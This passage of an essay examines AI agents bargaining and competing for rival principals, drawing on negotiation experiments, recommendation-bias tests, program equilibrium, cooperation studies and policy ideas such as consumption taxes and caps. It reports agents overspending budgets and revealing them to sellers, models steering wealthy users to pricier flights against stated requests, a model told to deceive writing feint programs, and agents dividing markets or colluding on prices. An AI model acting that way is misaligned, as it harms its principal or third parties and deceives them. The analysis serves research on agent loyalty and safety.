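Negotiation experiments do put two principals on opposite sides, and once a deal is certain, bargaining over the price is zero-sum.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. They compared deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker one, either GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1–2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent received 7–14% less. These are changes in price, so the loss of profit would have been proportionally larger. The comparison used 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and since the products included houses, a few expensive ones may have dominated the averages.

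Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained on their behalf without further instructions. The company ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either its best model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5.

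For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the two mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If Ben's agent were weaker than Ana's, he might fall behind her for years without realising he had a reason to replace it.

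In delegation theory, a principal can gain by giving an agent more combative preferences. But in Anthropic's study of a market where colleagues sold each other items such as ping-pong balls, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Using a better model did help. Bargaining between colleagues over such items is a mild test of aggressive instructions.

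Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its success. A good agent can improve a weak bargaining position, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage. In the MERIT study, buyers all did worse when they faced a monopoly, whichever model represented them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which included GPT-5.2, found that the split of the gains depended on both which company had made the model and the principals' circumstances. In one set of trials where delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's share fell to about 37%.

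### Is the agent on its principal's side?

All this assumes that an agent at least tries to get its principal what they asked for, but Zhu and colleagues found that some failed to get it. Buyers' agents based on Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases, and agents with larger budgets tended to settle early and get smaller discounts. Some told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

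AI agents can also fail more subtly, by steering richer users towards more expensive products. *Et Tu, Brute?* measured this in 325,000 trials with 13 models. The fictional users made identical requests for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes but had different emails and personal profiles. On average, the flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users.

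Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users could be good service if rich people prefer comfort, but it is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was far smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Opus 4.8 ($20), so these models mostly did as the user asked. Stating a maximum price nearly closed the gap for most capable models. Ana would therefore be wise to give her agent numerical limits, though it is harder to set one for how far the agent may go against Ben.

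Developers may not have trained agents to be loyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the usual aims, doesn't specify how it should protect a principal's interests from somebody else. If Ana's agent gives Ben's agent an honest and useful answer, it could give away her plans. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that most tests of agents involve only a user and some tools, although companies already sell agents that dispute bills or make sales calls for their customers.

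The least tested of the three matters is whether an agent will pursue status for a principal at other people's expense. None of these experiments gave an agent a principal who wanted to outrank a particular person and let it choose between improving the principal's work and damaging the rival's. Researchers could easily design such a test by having the same agent serve two versions of Ana, one who wants to be well known and one who wants to be better known than Ben, and varying how much effort it takes to help her or hurt him. A loyal agent should hurt Ben only in the second version, and only when doing so takes little enough effort, though an agent with some concern for other people might refuse even then.

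Larger tests are also missing. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system combines shared rules, real autonomy, a large population that interacts over time, and agents that pursue separate aims, whether their own or their users'. A research field in which everyone had an agent would have all of these features.

### Older models and newer ones

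Many of these results come from models that are now far behind the best. Findings about one model's temperament, such as Llama 4 Maverick's apparent spite, are probably weak evidence about its successors, because developers change their training between versions. Newer models also make fewer simple mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 went over budget in about 6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 2%.

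Differences between agents are more likely to persist, because they depend only on how good one agent is relative to another. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were both far more capable than GPT-3.5, but the gap between them still cost people money.

More capable models have not reliably been more considerate or more loyal. In *MemeEconomy*, the threat of elimination affected Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 most, although the small Gemma models chose harmful memes most often overall. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, the gap in recommended flight prices grew with model size among the GPT-5 models, from $13 for the smallest to $107 for the largest. The gap was $92 for the newer GPT-5.5.

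The older experiments may also miss what a stronger agent could do. Most of them offered a model a few options or a short conversation. An agent that can work for days could read every paper Ben has written and write to everyone who might give him a prize. Asking a model to choose between four rows of points can't test whether it would do that.

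## What could limit the waste and the harm?

Neither Ana nor Ben has much reason to restrain their agent unless the other does the same, so a limit has to come from someone who can impose it on both, or from an agreement that neither can break unnoticed.

### Taxes on positional spending

To curb positional arms races, Robert Frank proposes a steeply progressive tax on each family's annual consumption. In *Saving Grace*, published in Cornell Alumni Magazine, he explains that a family would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, after a deduction of, say, $30,000 for a family of four. The rate might start at 10% and rise with consumption. Suppose the top rate is 100%, and a family that already spends $10 million a year is considering a $2 million wing for its mansion. With the tax, the wing would cost $4 million. If the family builds a $1 million wing instead, it pays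 $1 million in tax and can save the other $2 million. Its rich neighbours face the same choice, and if they all build half as much, its house compares with theirs just as it would have without the tax.

Frank would prefer to tax each good according to the harm its use does to other people, but governments lack the information. He thinks a tax on all consumption would work almost as well. This is the most doubtful part of his argument, because the tax would treat spending on costly surgery or a long holiday the same as spending on a mansion, unless the law made exceptions. Some luxuries also become cheap everyday goods after rich people pay for the early versions, and a steep tax might delay that.

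Some economists may reject such policies because they don't want to give weight to envy. Frank replies that the tax doesn't imply approval of envy, just as a charge for dumping waste doesn't imply approval of pollution.

In 1987 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng went further and argued that taxes on goods people value for their price are burden-free. Suppose diamonds cost $2,000 a carat and a man wants to give his fiancée one that cost $4,000, so he buys two carats. If the government adds a tax of $2,000 a carat, he can buy a one-carat diamond that also costs $4,000 and shows his devotion just as well. The government collects $2,000, and he loses nothing he cared about. The argument requires buyers to care only about the price, which is true of few goods. The Indonesian bank's platinum card came fairly close, but people also value a bigger house for its extra room.

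### Fees, caps and lotteries

Neither tax would do much about an agent whose letters cost almost nothing to send, but a contest's organiser could apply Ng's reasoning directly. In the earlier example, ten researchers with agents compete for a chair worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 0.1 to produce and 0.05 to read. If the university charges a fee of 0.9 per unit, the researchers will still spend 90 between them, but 81 of it will go to the university. Alternatively, the university could accept at most 9 units from each researcher.

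| | Total effort | Researchers' spending | Fees collected | Cost of reading | Resources used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 900 | 90 | 0 | 45 | 135 |
| Fee of 0.9 per unit | 90 | 90 | 81 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Cap of 9 units each | 90 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Each researcher has a 10% chance in all three cases. The fee and the cap save the same resources, but only the cap lets the researchers keep the savings. A fee would also discourage researchers with less money more than others.

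A cap can only limit what the organiser can count. STOC limited each author to five submissions, but no committee could track the hours an agent spends polishing each one or promoting its author elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest caps or priority queues for platforms where the agents of well-resourced users take most of the appointment slots. They also warn that agents might learn to flood a channel with messages to get ahead, or find ways around the rules.

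A lottery among qualified candidates removes the reason to do more than qualify. Suppose qualifying takes 9 units of effort, which an agent can produce for 0.9. Ten candidates would then gain 9.1 each on average, compared with 1 in the contest. But that gain would attract more people. If competing also means giving up something worth 1, as in the earlier example of entry, people would keep joining until there were 52 candidates, who together would use up about 99, almost the full value of the chair. A lottery therefore saves much only if the standard keeps most people out, which requires that an agent can't meet it for them. It also works best when the qualified candidates are close in ability.

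Judging only a few works, as the theory faculty propose, makes extra output less valuable. Suppose the quality of Ana's papers varies at random between 0 and 100. If a committee counts papers, her hundredth is worth as much to her as her first. If it judges only her best three, their average quality will be about 82 if she writes ten papers, 90 if she writes twenty and 98 if she writes a hundred. She still benefits from writing more, but the gain from each extra paper shrinks quickly.

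### Agreements between principals

If no organiser steps in, Ana and Ben could agree to compete less by doing without agents. In the earlier example, each paid 10 for an agent and ended up with 15, but both would have had 25 if neither had bought one.

Many social media users seem to be in a similar position. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much the students would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if they left alone and then if the researchers also asked all the other participants at their university to leave. Finally, they asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave together. The students knew that their answers could lead to real offers. The table shows the average answers of current users.

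| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave. When the researchers asked about maps apps in the same way, people wanted the apps to exist, so the method doesn't automatically find that people want a product gone. The most common reason users gave for staying on the platforms was fear of missing out.

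These averages may not apply to all students. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have disliked the platforms more than the rest did. The researchers would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and respondents to the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt that it would happen probably did not create the trap.

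A promise might not be enough. The middle row of the table shows that the average user still wanted to be paid to leave, even if the researchers asked everyone else to leave. Some students might therefore vote for a joint exit and then stay. The temptation to cheat can be much stronger in a contest. If the ten competing researchers privately agree to make 9 units of effort each, one of them could secretly make about 204, win 72% of the time and raise their expected payoff from 9 to 51. To enforce the pact, someone would have to check what each agent did and punish cheating.

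People may feel trapped by status goods too. In a 2023 draft paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% would rather have a new model every two years than every year. These questions were hypothetical, but the second resembles the situation of someone who must keep replacing an agent because rivals replace theirs.

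Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that their results particularly support restricting features that make people more afraid of being left out. A business can gain from such features because they can keep users by making it worse to leave than to stay. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, describes research at the University of New South Wales that reached a similar conclusion without relying on addiction. An AI company could keep users this way by having Ana's agent alert her whenever Ben's had been busy.

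### Agreements between agents

Agents may be better than people at proving that they will keep a promise. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the earlier contest where high effort lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, Ana and Ben could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, make a low effort. Otherwise, make a high effort." Because the programs match, both players make a low effort, tie and get 0. If Ben submits any other program, Ana's makes a high effort and he gets at most −0.5. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs like this allow cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

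His second theorem shows that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by their own choices, including random ones, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to minimize their payoff, which here is −0.5. Suppose Ana's program chooses high effort half the time and Ben's never does. Ana then gets 0.25 on average and Ben gets −0.5. Ben would prefer a fair agreement, but he can't improve his payoff by submitting a different program, because Ana's would respond with high effort every time. Agents that can bind themselves therefore still have to bargain over the terms, and the stronger bargainer may get most of the benefit.

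Requiring identical programs is also impractical, since two programs that differ by a single space would not match. Programs could instead try to predict what their opponents will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament where such predictions were so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. In another experiment, a model told to deceive wrote programs that used feints, but they did little better than their opponents. Newer models are probably more accurate at reading code. But even a model that read code perfectly would see only the program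 it was given, so Ana could submit an honest program and then run a second agent that Ben doesn't know about.

Agents don't need to read each other's code if someone else enforces the agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then changed the rules to see what would make it cooperate. The table gives average payoffs, where 0% is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff if everyone does.

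| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Players meet once, with no other arrangement | 7% |
| Players change partners and see each partner's record | 23–32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Players can sign contracts that reward or penalise actions | 80% |

In a simulation where users moved to whichever models earned the most, payoffs rose to 99–100% with repeated meetings, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of them. Self-interested agents can therefore learn to hold back when the rules reward it.

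In the contest between Ana and Ben, the contract could require anyone who makes a high effort to pay the other person 0.6. High effort raises a person's payoff by 0.5 before the payment, so neither agent would choose it. But somebody has to measure effort and collect the money. The software did both in the experiments, but this would be much harder in a research field. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that bad equilibria remain. If everyone expects the others to reject the contract and compete, nobody gains by doing otherwise.

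### Equal budgets on a platform

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way to make competition between agents fairer without asking them to hold back. A platform would give each user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to explain what makes a distribution fair. The auction's outcome passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

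Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and a conference offers one main talk and a block of computing time. Ana values the talk at 80 and the computing time at 20, while Ben values them at 30 and 70. If Ana's agent spends all its credits on the talk and Ben's spends all its credits on the computing time, neither would want to swap. Ana also can't use a higher salary to outbid Ben.

If Ben values the talk and the computing time as Ana does, whoever misses the talk will envy the other, unless the computing time and any leftover credits make up for it. The credits might be enough if they help that person win the next talk, so that Ana and Ben take turns. But even a perfect auction would not satisfy Ben's wish to be ahead, because he might prefer his own purchases to Ana's and still mind that people admire her more.

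Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want theirs to take part. If people could buy credits with money, the rich would regain their advantage. A platform can auction only what it controls, which might include a conference talk but not the respect of Ana's colleagues.

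### What developers can ask of an agent

Developers can limit what an agent does to people other than its principal, but general rules may not settle what counts as fair competition. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, has a rule against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse such requests, much as "an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law". The rule concerns far greater power than a university chair brings, and the passage mentions competition law only as a comparison, so it gives Ana's agent no guidance on how many honest letters it may send to conference organisers.

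A rule against deception would not limit the letters either, because they are honest. To limit them, a developer would need a rule about quantity, such as sending no more unsolicited messages than a person could reasonably write. The developer could also have the agent ignore Ana's wish for rank, so that the agent would not work against Ben just to widen her lead.

A developer that adopts such rules could lose customers. In the earlier contest between Ana and Ben, someone whose rival has an effective agent would pay up to about 14 for an equally good one. If a developer restrained its agent so much that it gave no advantage, its customers would have the same incentive to switch.

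Tewolde and colleagues found something similar when models met only once. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it earned the least and disappeared from the simulated market. It had other weaknesses besides generosity. It also did worst with mediators and contracts, and sometimes chose at random after working out which choice was better. Still, the result suggests that a lone cooperative agent may not survive among uncooperative ones unless the rules protect it.

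A developer could lose fewer customers if its agent limited its letters only when competing with agents that do the same. This is Tennenholtz's program on a larger scale, and it would work best if all the leading AI companies adopted it.

### When restraint is a cartel

Businesses that agree to compete less are a cartel, and competition law exists largely to stop them. In the earlier example of two firms, the owners gained most when their agents agreed to sell less, but buyers lost almost half of their own gain. The tools that help agents avoid waste would work equally well for forming a cartel. For example, a program that makes a low effort when it meets a copy of itself could also keep prices high.

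Agents may be able to collude without an explicit agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of collusion in Germany's retail petrol market after pricing algorithms arrived in 2017. One explanation is that learning algorithms try too few alternatives to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Forcing them to experiment more seems to bring prices closer to the competitive level. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which language model agents divided up markets without being told to.

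Restraint among researchers can also harm everyone who relies on their discoveries. In the example of the ten researchers, a cap removes 810 units of effort and saves 121.5, or 0.15 per unit, so the cap is worthwhile only if an average unit benefits outsiders by less than 0.15, before counting the time spent reading what it produces. Most extra self-nominations for prizes probably benefit outsiders less than that, but many extra experiments probably benefit them more. A limit on self-nominations would therefore be safer than a limit on effort in general, and might lead researchers to put more effort into experiments.

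An agreement to compete less can also protect people who are already ahead. If nobody publicises their work, colleagues will rely more on the names they know. That would suit Ana if she were already famous, but make it harder for Ben or a newcomer to catch up. Established researchers might believe they were only ending a wasteful race.

The objection is strongest when the competitors set the limits themselves. A university pays to have applications read and also wants good research, so it has more reason than the applicants to distinguish useful effort from waste. AI companies are competitors too, so agreements between them to restrain their agents deserve the same suspicion as the researchers' pact. A law that bound every developer would not depend on such an agreement. Companies that followed it would not lose customers to less restrained domestic rivals, though they might lose some to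 foreign ones. But legislators would have to decide which kinds of competition to limit, probably with advice from the companies that sell the agents.
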